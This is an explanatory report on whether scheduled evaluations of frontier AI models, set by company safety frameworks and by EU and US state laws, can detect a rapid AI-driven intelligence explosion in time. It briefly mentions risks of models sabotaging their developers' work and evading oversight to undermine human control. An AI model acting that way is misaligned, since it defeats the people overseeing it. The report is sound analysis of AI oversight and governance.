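# Can periodic evaluations of frontier AI models catch a fast intelligence explosion?

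## What is an evaluation schedule, and what would it have to catch?

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. The few companies that train them also test them for abilities that could contribute to a catastrophe. These tests are called dangerous-capability evaluations. Testers give the model tasks from a hazardous field, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone with little training towards a biological weapon, and see how far it gets. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists fields including cyber, chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, psychological manipulation, autonomy, and AI research and development. AI research and development belongs on the list, even though improving training methods harms nobody directly, because a model that is good at it can help build a successor that may be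 better at everything else on the list.

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for, when it tests, and what it does if they appear. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed the idea in 2023 and later compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine of the twelve set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that require stronger safeguards. These safeguards are mostly tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy) and restrictions on what users can get out of the model. Eight policies also name conditions under which the company would halt development. The company takes none of these steps until somebody runs a test, so the timing of tests matters a good deal.

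Evaluations are periodic rather than continuous partly because a serious one takes a lot of work. A model that refuses a dangerous request may still be able to carry it out, so testers retrain it to stop refusing, give it tools, and build software that lets it work through long tasks. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that without this effort, the result may fall well short of what the model can do. Testers also have to work from a saved copy, because a model in training keeps changing.

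Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, discuss the same trade-off for outside reviewers who would work inside an AI company. They write that the right interval depends on how quickly the systems change and how much each review costs. The same reasoning applies to a company's tests of its own models. If a system barely changes in six months, testing it every six months misses almost nothing. Charnock and colleagues think frontier AI already changes too fast for periodic reviews, and they would prefer permanent reviewers. The case for periodic testing assumes that models change slowly enough between tests, and AI-driven AI research would strain that assumption.

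### Calendar, growth and event triggers

An evaluation schedule is the rule for when a model must be tested. Car maintenance illustrates the main kinds of trigger such a rule can use. An annual roadworthiness inspection has a calendar trigger, since it falls due however far the car has been driven. A service every 15,000 kilometres has a growth trigger, since it depends on how much the car is used, however long that takes. A mechanic's check before someone buys the car has an event trigger.

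A calendar trigger requires a test of an AI model every set number of months. A growth trigger requires one when computing power or measured capability has risen by a set factor since the last test. An event trigger requires one before the company takes a particular step, such as a public release, a large training run, or internal deployment. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that made it, often before any release.

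Charnock and colleagues point out that a fixed date removes the need for someone to decide that another review is due, though the date may not fall when a review is most needed. If progress becomes twice as fast, a six-month schedule also allows twice as much progress between reviews.

Event triggers can time a test to when the risk changes, but someone has to define the event, recognise it and report it. Charnock and colleagues find each step fragile. Many of the relevant events are visible only from inside the company, and some triggers, such as a serious incident, may bring scrutiny only after the harm. They also observe that a model meant only for internal use can escape tests triggered by a planned public release. That gap matters a great deal here, because a model can do AI research for its developer without ever being released.

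### Effective compute

A growth trigger needs a measure of growth, and the usual candidate is effective compute. Compute is the amount of calculation used to train a model. A developer can improve a model by using more compute or using it more efficiently, and effective compute combines the two. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines it as the increase in raw computation that would have produced the same performance with no new algorithms.

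Suppose a company trains a new model with three times the compute of its last one, and its researchers have also found methods that need only a third as much compute to reach any given result. These gains multiply, so the new model performs as if the company had kept its old methods and used nine times the compute.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the efficiency gain formally. If A is the old method and A′ the new one, the gain is the number f for which A′ with compute C/f performs as well as A with compute C. In the example, f is 3. A new model built using A′ and physical compute C′ has effective compute f × C′.

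The second factor, algorithmic gains, is too large to leave out. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that physical training compute grew roughly 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released about four years apart. It adds algorithmic gains of about threefold a year, or about 80-fold over the four years, for a combined increase of some 800,000-fold. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the same rate to estimate that a model that took 10,000 top-end chips to train in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 two years later.

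Developers can't measure effective compute directly, so they have to estimate it. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, explains one reason the estimate is shaky: the same innovation might cut the compute needed by a factor of two for a very small model and a factor of ten for a very large one, so no single value of f describes it. The formal definition above allows for this by letting f vary with C. Some gains also come after training, from changes such as better prompting or better surrounding software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) cites an analysis in which a single improvement of this kind often helped as much, in particular domains, as increasing training compute more than fivefold. A company that counted only its training runs would record no growth in effective compute from these improvements.

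There is still a decent argument for tying tests to growth. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts as a working assumption that general capabilities rise fairly smoothly with compute, data and research effort, but it does not assume that they rise smoothly over calendar time. If AI systems supply the research effort, that input can itself grow very quickly, and capabilities that rise gradually relative to inputs may rise steeply from month to month. On this view, triggering tests by growth rather than by date would keep the amount of change between two tests roughly constant.

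Infrequent tests can also make a gradual rise in performance look sudden. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that very large jumps in performance are rare, especially when researchers measure at close intervals. Some apparent jumps appear because only a few models cover an enormous range of compute.

### The stages of the climb

The schedule has to catch an intelligence explosion that builds in several stages. In the first, AI speeds up human researchers by writing code, reading papers and running experiments for them. This stage has arrived. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026) described AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading companies.

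In the second stage AI replaces the researchers. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, distinguishes replacing people from helping them by asking what would happen to output if the humans were removed. In farming, output would fall to nothing, because the tractors and harvesters that have raised yields enormously still need people to run them. Similarly, evidence that AI makes researchers much faster does not show that it could manage without them.

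The newsletter names three milestones along this line. AI reaches adequacy in a field when work there would continue without humans, however badly. It reaches parity when removing the AI would slow the work more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would speed the work up, as in chess, where a human partner now only hinders the computer. The newsletter uses "full automation" of AI research to mean a point a little beyond parity, where a leading company could dismiss its entire technical staff and slow down by less than a quarter.

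Supremacy in AI research corresponds to the third stage, in which AI outperforms the best human researchers. The fourth is superintelligence, which AI Futures (2025), a forecasting group, defines as being much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The third stage covers only AI research, but AI that reached it could work on whatever was still missing for the fourth.

These definitions are more clear-cut than anything a company could observe. Planned Obsolescence argues that nobody hands a research programme over to machines that could only just keep it going, so nobody runs the experiment that would reveal adequacy. The milestone may therefore pass without any event that a scheduled test could be tied to.

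### Why software comes first

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual activity would design better machines than people could, because designing machines is an intellectual activity. He concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) distinguishes three feedback loops that could drive one. AI could improve AI software, improve chip design, or, with robots, produce more chips.

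In the software loop, an AI system finds a better way to train AI systems. The company uses that method to train its next model on the chips it already owns. That model is a better researcher and finds a further improvement, and so on. Each chip does more with the same number of calculations, so in the terms used above, f rises while C′ stays the same. If this loop ran fast enough to make AI progress accelerate by itself, it would produce a software intelligence explosion. Whether it would run that fast is disputed, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first and experiments also use compute.

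Forethought gives several reasons to expect the software loop to start before the others. The work happens entirely on computers. AI companies have direct access to their own workflows and can generate the data needed to automate them. The delays are also shorter. Training a new leading model takes about three months, and fine-tuning an existing one takes much less. Factories need many months to adapt to a new chip design, and building new factories takes years.

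For outside observers, this is the least convenient loop to come first, because a better training algorithm can stay on a company's own servers, while a build-up of chips leaves a trail of orders, deliveries and construction sites. Some rules use computing power to decide which models need testing. Forethought concludes that rapid software progress would soon make such rules out of date for the leading developers, and that tracking this progress would require evaluating the strongest systems in use inside the companies.

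### The question, stated exactly

W is the earliest time at which a test would show a sign worth acting on, and D is the time at which the system reaches a level that is dangerous without stronger safeguards. A test helps only if it starts no earlier than W and the company can finish it, decide what the results mean and act on them before D. The evaluation time, E, is the time from the start of testing to a decision. The response time, R, is the time it then takes to put safeguards in place or stop the work.

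The question is whether a scheduled test will start after W and at least E + R before D.

With tests at a fixed interval T, the worst luck is a test that starts just before W, which leaves the whole interval to wait. A schedule can promise to catch the climb only if

T + E + R ≤ D − W.

As an invented example, a company might test its models every six months, take one month to evaluate the results, and need two more to respond. If the warning sign appears just after a test, the company won't finish responding until nine months later. The schedule will therefore always work if a year passes between the warning sign and the dangerous level. If only five months pass, it will work only if a test happens to fall within two months of the warning sign.

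A company can lengthen W by setting its alarm at a lower level of capability, which widens the safety buffer, the distance between that level and the dangerous one. But it sets the buffer in units of capability, and the inequality is in months, so the same buffer can take two years to cross at one rate of progress and a few weeks at another. Growth triggers have the advantage of automatically shortening T as progress speeds up. But E and R do not shrink with it, so past a certain speed the next test is due before the company has acted on the results of the last one.

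The timing of tests is a separate problem from whether they measure the right thing, which is also serious. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* judges that current tests are generally not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability, so even a well-timed test can give the wrong answer. To isolate timing, it helps to assume that the tests are accurate. This assumption favors the schedules. A schedule that would miss the climb even with perfect tests will do no better with real ones, but one that would catch it under this assumption might still fail in practice. Inaccurate tests can also affect timing, because a test that understates what a model can do will show the first warning sign late, and each week of delay in W leaves one less week before D.

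## When do current company policies and laws require evaluation?

The interval between tests, T, is the easiest term in the inequality above to control, because a company or legislature can set it in a policy or law. In 2023 and 2024, three leading developers set it as a multiple of effective compute, and two of them also set it as a number of months. By 2026, they had removed most of these numbers. They now tie testing mainly to releases and to their own judgement that a model has become more dangerous. The fixed intervals that remain in company policies and laws mostly apply to reports rather than tests.

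A duty to report is weaker than a duty to test at the same interval. If a company must test every three months, its newest result is never much more than three months old. A company that only has to publish a report every three months can base it on tests from any time since the last report, or argue that earlier results still hold. Reports let outsiders see what the company knew and when, which tests alone do not, but they can't reveal a warning sign that nobody in the company has looked for.

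### Anthropic's first schedule

Anthropic was the first major AI company to publish a frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. In the first version, Anthropic (2023) committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even during a training run, and also every three months. The three-month interval was meant to catch gains made after training, such as those from fine-tuning, which a count of training compute would miss.

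The policy also had a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that the tests were supposed to raise the alarm while a model was still a factor of six in effective compute below the dangerous level. If the dangerous level is 60 units, the alarm should go off at 10. In the worst case, a model passes its test at just under 10 units and is not tested again until its effective compute has quadrupled to just under 40. The second test then raises the alarm, and the company has to finish testing and respond before effective compute grows by another factor of 1.5.

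According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a review of the policy by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before the next level. With a pause available, a slow response delays the company but doesn't let the model pass the threshold.

### Why Anthropic doubled the interval

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger and extended the three-month interval to six months. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) reported that it had completed its most recent evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. The delay gave its teams time to improve elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's full capabilities. The company said it had extended the interval to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" and had also cleared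 up an ambiguity in how the old policy defined the interval.

The three-day delay hardly matters, but the same review also reports that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, which is more worrying. Testers had not always let the model reason in writing before it answered, or given it several attempts and kept the best. Anthropic judged the risk of seriously underestimating its models' capabilities to be low, but it had nearly met a short deadline with weaker tests than it could have run. Anthropic's later *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains in its list of changes that the three-month schedule had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

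One reason for a longer interval is that the same people run the tests and improve them, so two hurried rounds may reveal less than one careful round. This holds only while models change slowly enough for the careful round to come in time. A company could also keep the short interval by hiring more testers or automating more of their work.

Anthropic dropped the fixed sixfold buffer in the same revision. It had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish such a buffer, and its techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered this a minimal risk while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale, but said quantitative predictions might become necessary in future. The first schedule's fourfold testing interval and sixfold buffer ensured a safety margin only if someone could tell how far a model was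 from the dangerous level, and the tests were not precise enough for that.

### How the six-month schedule worked

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the revised schedule, which had two steps. The company first made a preliminary assessment of whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one to go through full testing. A model met that description if automated tests in risky fields showed a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute, or if six months' worth of fine-tuning and other elicitation improvements had accumulated. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing, although the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, could order it anyway.

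The six-month rule was an unusual calendar trigger. Anthropic wanted to measure how much these later improvements had raised a model's abilities, but it had no metric for that, so it counted months instead. As with other calendar triggers, a model's abilities could therefore grow more between evaluations when progress sped up.

The growth trigger required Anthropic to keep measuring a model with quicker tests, so that it would know when effective compute had grown by a factor of four and a full test was due. It planned to track effective compute during training using a weighted collection of datasets in areas such as coding and science. This method was still under development, and Anthropic called it an open research question.

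The second step, the comprehensive assessment, required Anthropic to map how someone could cause harm with the model, test for the abilities they would need, and make a serious effort to elicit those abilities. Anthropic also had to forecast informally how further training and elicitation might improve the results before the next round. If a model fell just below a threshold, the Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready.

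Under the policy, testing and the resulting decision would ideally be complete within about a month of a model becoming notably more capable. In the terms used earlier, T was at most about six months, and the target for E was about one month.

In the years before the policy, the two triggers would have required evaluations about equally often. Anthropic estimated in a footnote that between 2018 and early 2024, training compute grew about 4.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency improved 2.8-fold, and improvements made after training added a further threefold gain, for a combined 35-fold a year. At that rate, a fourfold gain takes a little under five months, or nearly seven without the improvements made after training. If progress were faster, the growth trigger would come first, provided that the company's measure of growth kept up with actual progress.

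Under the policy, Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds by showing that a model could not yet do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. The company would test for the thresholds themselves only once a model could do those tasks. The lower threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.

By early 2026, Anthropic could still test its models on schedule, but the results alone no longer settled whether a model had crossed the entry-level threshold. In February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective assessment than it would like. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the work of its users or developers, as it had promised to do for every future model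 clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5.

### From test dates to report dates

Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 partly as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, in which the company describes what its models can do and what safeguards it has, and explains why it thinks the remaining risk is justified.

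Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in effect from 8 July 2026, requires a Risk Report every three to six months, including evaluations of each covered model's capabilities and behaviour and their results. It drops the fourfold compute trigger and the one-month period for completing a round of tests. Anthropic explains that AI is moving too quickly for it to specify in advance which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. The policy now asks for a strong argument that a model is safe, with evaluations as part of the evidence.

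Each Risk Report describes the situation on a coverage date, which may fall up to 30 days before publication. Anthropic added this allowance in July so that it could be thorough without having to incorporate very recent changes at short notice. It gave a similar reason for lengthening the testing interval in 2024. The allowance also increases the longest possible wait before a report covers a new model. For example, if a report has a coverage date of 1 January and appears on 31 January, it can omit a stronger model that the company starts using internally on 2 January. The next report need not appear until the end of July, nearly seven months after that internal use began.

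The policy has a separate rule meant to close such gaps. Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it publicly releases a model it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already publicly analysed. It must do the same for an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing aims its developers did not intend) or automated AI research.

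### What starts the 30-day clock

For an internal model, the deadline is counted from the date Anthropic determines that the model is significantly riskier than its predecessors, and the model may have existed for months by then. If the company begins using a model on 1 March and makes this determination on 1 June, the analysis is due on 1 July, four months after use began. The policy sets no time limit for making the determination, and the evidence for it would normally come from tests that have no scheduled date either.

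The regular Risk Reports also depend on Anthropic's judgement. They cover every publicly released model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic has determined, by the time of publication, that it poses significantly greater risks than the models in an earlier report. Anthropic must classify an internal model this way if it is deploying the model for large-scale, fully autonomous research. A software intelligence explosion would begin in a similar situation, so the rule should at least bring the most obvious case into a report, though possibly late. A model could speed up AI research a great deal while people still direct the work, and during that time Anthropic would decide whether to include it.

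Some of Anthropic's other rules make it harder to delay an inconvenient judgement. Staff can report suspected breaches anonymously, and an outside party reviews compliance with the main procedures about once a year. Each Risk Report must also discuss whether decisions made between reports to deploy the models in its scope internally still appear reasonable. These checks encourage honesty, but they happen after the model is in use, and a slow determination would not in itself break the 30-day rule.

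Anthropic may review models earlier than its timing rules require. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) has sections on its coverage of unreleased models and on a review process before internal deployment. This review would happen before a model did any research, whereas the 30-day rule can apply only after a judgement about the model's risk.

A company's determination that a threshold has been met can differ from its test results, as Anthropic's did in November 2026. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) compares two documents that Anthropic produced a day apart. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which describes the model and its safety tests, the company said that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold for automated AI research, though it was uncertain. In a stock-market filing the next day, it said that it had determined the threshold to be met, based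 on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first concerns a single model and the second concerns the company's direction.

It is encouraging that Anthropic acknowledged what it expected without waiting for one model to test positive, but this leaves some duties unclear. Under version 3.4, Anthropic must send a Risk Report to an outside reviewer if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that matters for judging the risk. A model counts as highly capable when Anthropic concludes that the model itself crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It is unclear whether a determination based on future models triggers this requirement for any model in use today.

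The schedule is also easy to change. The policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. The board must approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission, and Anthropic must publish each new version by the day it takes effect. The newsletter writer thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the document is a plan of action with no real commitments, because the company can rewrite it at any time and so everything rests on trust. That slightly overstates the case, since outsiders can at least check whether Anthropic keeps to a published interval. But the history supports the main point, because Anthropic changed the three-month test deadline when it proved inconvenient, and openly explained why.

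### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also began by tying evaluations to growth in effective compute. In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. OpenAI's draft Preparedness Framework of December 2023 was stricter. It called for testing as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in capability, including whenever effective compute had more than doubled or researchers had made a major algorithmic breakthrough.

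If effective compute grows 64-fold, a rule based on doubling calls for about six rounds of tests, Anthropic's fourfold rule for three, and Google DeepMind's sixfold rule for two. The companies had no established science of how capabilities grow from which to derive these multiples, so the differences mostly reflect how much testing each company thought worthwhile.

Google no longer uses a fixed multiple. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, requires a full assessment of dangerous capabilities before a new frontier model's first external deployment. Google can skip the assessment for a low-risk deployment, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the responsible internal body finds the risk acceptable. After release, Google must fully assess a new version of the model if it judges that the version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and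 that this improvement could undermine Google's reasons for considering the risk acceptable.

To find out whether a version has improved that much, Google runs a lighter check on various checkpoints, or saved copies, when a round of post-training ends. This check uses general benchmarks and basic facts about the model, such as its size, and may include simplified versions of the dangerous-capability tests. It resembles Anthropic's old preliminary assessment, except that Google judges whether the change is "material" instead of using the factor of four. Google also says it may test more often if the rate of progress makes its safety buffer too small. This could shorten the interval between tests when that is needed, but Google does not commit to doing so.

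Google's review requirement for internal models depends on the kind of risk. For misuse, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, Google requires a review of remaining risk only before external deployment. That makes some sense, because the main threat comes from outside users and the company has other controls on its own staff. For AI research and misalignment, Google also requires the review for "high-risk" internal deployments once a model reaches the relevant capability level.

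Under Google's framework, the firm deadline for a full assessment is external deployment, and the internal review applies only to a model that Google already knows has reached a dangerous level. A model kept inside the company could therefore do a good deal of research before a full assessment came due. The lighter checks during development might show sooner that it had reached a dangerous level. Google's own experience might too, since Google may consider how much its models have sped up its work, as well as test results, when judging whether they have reached the AI research levels. Google also promises periodic assessments of misalignment risk once a model can evade basic oversight well enough that it might undermine human control. The framework sets no interval for these assessments, and its only yearly deadline is for a review of the framework itself.

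OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 likewise replaced its numerical trigger with a list of events. The framework covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI's existing safeguards do not address. Examples include frontier models that OpenAI plans to release, updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable, and significant agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) that OpenAI uses only internally, if they substantially advance the frontier. Covering internal agents is an advantage over a rule tied to release alone, though someone at OpenAI has to decide that an agent is significant and the advance substantial.

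OpenAI's 2025 framework also divides tests into two kinds. "Scalable evaluations" are automated tests that OpenAI can run often to see whether a model may have crossed a threshold. OpenAI introduced them partly to keep up with more frequent model updates. "Deep dives" are slower studies that check the automated results, such as expert attempts to draw out dangerous behaviour or laboratory work with human participants. This division helps with the problem Anthropic had in 2024, because the frequent tests no longer have to be thorough, but a decision that needs a deep dive still has to wait for it. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its new checks during training are one alternative to testing at fixed intervals.

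A testing schedule tied to releases also works only if companies keep releasing models. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up with development. Such a pause protects the public from some risks, but it also postpones any test required only at general release, while models can still improve inside the company. During a pause, required evaluations depend almost entirely on the rules for internal models.

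### The European Union's rules

GovAI describes these frameworks as a foundation for the EU AI Act and for California's and New York's AI laws. The laws differ from the frameworks more in what happens to a company that ignores its own rules than in when they require tests.

The EU AI Act requires companies to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The Act itself sets no interval for these evaluations. Companies can show that they comply by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must comply with the Act in some other way.

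Under the Code, a company must fully assess a model's systemic risk before placing it on the EU market. Between full assessments, throughout the model's life, it must also run lighter evaluations at "trigger points" that it chooses and explains in its own framework. The Code suggests defining these by time, training compute, stage of development, who has access to the model, or what tools it can use. It doesn't set an interval, so a company could adopt the old fourfold rule, a monthly test, or both.

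The one fixed interval is in the EU, where a company must give the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. It must update the report sooner if it has reason to think its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Both conditions also require a new full assessment, so the company must test the model as well as report on it. But the six-month update is not required if the model has not changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if it is at least as safe as a suitable reference model. The first exception avoids pointless work. The second could shift the assessment to the next model, which is sensible as long as that model arrives.

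The Code comes closest in current law to setting a recurring deadline for tests, but it is designed mainly for models on the market. Its lighter evaluations begin during development, so a model can be evaluated months before release. A model that a company uses only for its own research and never offers in Europe may fall outside the rules.

### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals with internal use more directly. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and review it at least once a year. Each must also publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model.

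SB 53 leaves the timing of tests to each company, which writes its own schedule into its framework. The law then requires the company to follow that framework, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A company that publishes a three-month testing rule may face a penalty for finishing three days late, whereas it would be hard to show that a company had broken a promise to test "as appropriate."

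Not all of a company's policies automatically become enforceable in this way. Anthropic says it handles the requirements of laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance frameworks, so California can't necessarily enforce the intervals in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

Every three months, SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They may substitute another reasonable schedule if they notify the office in writing. This rule is valuable for catching a fast intelligence explosion because it applies even if the company hasn't released a model or judged one unusually dangerous. But the word "any" means that a company only has to summarise assessments it has made, so a quarter with no new tests could produce a report with little in it. If several reports in a row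 were like this, officials could at least ask why.

New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's model. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework, which sets the timing of tests. The Act also requires them to report a serious safety incident within 72 hours, but that deadline starts only after something has gone wrong. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These can show whether a company has kept to its testing schedule, but because they are yearly, they could reveal a missed test long after it would have been useful.

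The table below lists the current rules. "Test" marks a duty to evaluate a model, and "report" marks a duty to publish or submit information.

| Rule | Trigger | Interval | Are internal models covered? | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Risk Report (report) | Calendar | 3 to 6 months | Only those it has determined pose significantly greater risks | Voluntary |
| Anthropic, analysis of one model (report) | Release of a significantly more capable model, or a determination about an internal one | For internal models, 30 days from the determination | Yes, after the determination | Voluntary |
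| Google, full capability assessment (test) | First external deployment, then material capability change | None | No fixed deadline; separate review of high-risk internal use at set capability levels | Voluntary |
| OpenAI, 2025 framework (test) | Deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold | None | Significant internal agents that substantially advance the frontier | Voluntary; rewrite announced |
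| EU Code, full assessment (test and report) | Market release, a weakened safety case, or calendar | 6 months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Before release; possibly not if never marketed | Code voluntary; AI Act binding |
| EU Code, lighter evaluations (test) | Trigger points the company defines | Company's choice | During development of models meant for the market | Code voluntary; AI Act binding |
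| California SB 53, release summary (report) | Release of a new or substantially modified model | None | No | Yes |
| California SB 53, internal-use summary (report) | Calendar | 3 months, or another reasonable schedule | Yes | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (company's own framework) | Set by the framework | Set by the framework | Depends on the framework | Yes, from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 (audit) | Calendar | 1 year | Not a test of a particular model | Yes, from 2028 |

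## How fast could the climb from automated research to superhuman systems be?

A company can choose T, but it has much less control over D − W, the time between the first useful warning and the dangerous level, because that depends on how fast the climb is. No company has handed all its research over to AI, so nobody has measured the speed of the climb. Forecasters estimate it using models of how research effort turns into better software, supplemented by surveys and a good deal of judgement. Their estimates of how long the climb would take range from a few months to many decades. Some cover only the period after AI has taken over all AI research, and don't estimate when or whether that will happen.

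### A model of the software loop

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, sets out a simple model that starts when a company deploys AI systems that can do all of its AI research. As an illustration, Davidson and Houlden replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI researchers that think 30 times as fast, which gives the company 900 times as much thinking as before. The company's stock of chips stays fixed from then on. Forethought also assumes that nobody pauses to understand the new systems, make them safe or assess legal risks, so the results describe a company that never waits for an evaluation.

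With 30 times as many researchers thinking 30 times as fast, software would improve about 15 times as fast, rather than 900 times, partly because research also needs experiments. Forethought attributes half of software progress to thinking and half to experiments, so the faster thinking multiplies the pace by the square root of 30, or about 5.5. The additional researchers multiply it by only about 2.8, because they duplicate each other's work and some steps have to wait for others.

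Five AI researchers estimated that systems able to fully automate AI research would make overall AI progress 2 to 20 times as fast, with an average estimate of 5. If software accounts for half of progress, that means a speed-up of 10 for software alone. When the same researchers estimated each source of gain separately, such as fewer bugs or more small experiments, their answers implied 28. Forethought settled on a range of 2 to 32, with a median of 8. It chose lower numbers because weaker AI systems will probably have found many of the easy improvements before full automation. It assumes that software has recently doubled about every three months, so the median speed-up would mean a doubling about every 11 days.

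What happens after this first jump depends on the returns to software research, which Forethought calls r. This is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles. A doubling of software means any improvement as useful as being able to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, so better software directly increases the effort going into the next improvement. If r is above 1, the extra effort more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding improvements, and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer and the explosion fades. At exactly 1, progress continues at a steady pace. In symbols,

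next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1)),

where p measures how much the pace rises when more researchers work at once. Forethought's median for p is 0.3. With that value and an r of 2.5, each doubling takes about 12% less time than the one before. With an r of 0.6, it takes about 15% more.

The last factor is how much AI software can improve before it reaches its limits. A person learns over a lifetime using roughly 10²⁴ computing operations, and Forethought assumes that training the first AI able to automate AI research will take about 10²⁸. AI would therefore need to become 10,000 times more efficient to match human learning. Forethought expects considerable room for improvement beyond that, partly because a brain sees far less data than it could use and evolved under tight physical constraints. It estimates the total possible gain at 6 to 16 factors of ten. Effective compute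 has recently grown about tenfold a year, so this amounts to 6 to 16 years of progress at recent rates.

In the model, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches its limit. Forethought's median starting value for r is 1.2, which drops below 1 a sixth of the way to that limit. In the median case, progress therefore accelerates at first but starts to slow long before software reaches the limit.

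### How much of the result is guesswork?

Forethought simulated the climb many times with values drawn at random from these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, software alone produced at least three years of AI progress within one year, and in about 40% it did so within four months. It produced at least ten years of progress within one year in about 20% of the runs, and within four months in about 10%. A year of progress means a year at the recent rate from chips and software combined, and three such years separated GPT-2 from ChatGPT.

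The initial speed-up alone gives a rough check of the 60%. Since software has supplied half of recent progress, fitting three years of progress into one requires software to improve six times as fast as before. Forethought gives equal weight to each doubling of the initial speed-up between 2 and 32, which puts about 60% of the probability above six. Fitting ten years into one requires a factor of 20, and about 17% of the probability lies above that. The one-year results are therefore close to what a constant pace after the initial speed-up would give, because the runs that accelerate roughly offset those that slow down. The four-month results depend more on acceleration, since three years of progress in four months requires software to improve 18 times as fast, and only about a fifth of the initial speed-ups are that large.

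One objection is that these inputs are largely guesses. The estimate of r, for example, starts with a measurement of 1.4 from computer vision research. Forethought doubles this to 2.8 because more efficient training also produces more capable models, then raises it to 4 to allow for improvements made after training. It lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer be devising methods for ever-larger collections of chips. Finally, it subtracts 0.5 because returns probably worsen over time. The result, 1.2, is so close to 1 that slightly different adjustments would turn acceleration into a slowdown.

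Forethought concedes most of this. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation, has little confidence in the specific numbers, and considers the distance to the limits especially uncertain. It defends only the broad conclusion that AI progress, averaged over a year, could easily be more than three times as fast as now and might be more than ten times as fast, but would not be 30 times as fast without a major change in how AI works.

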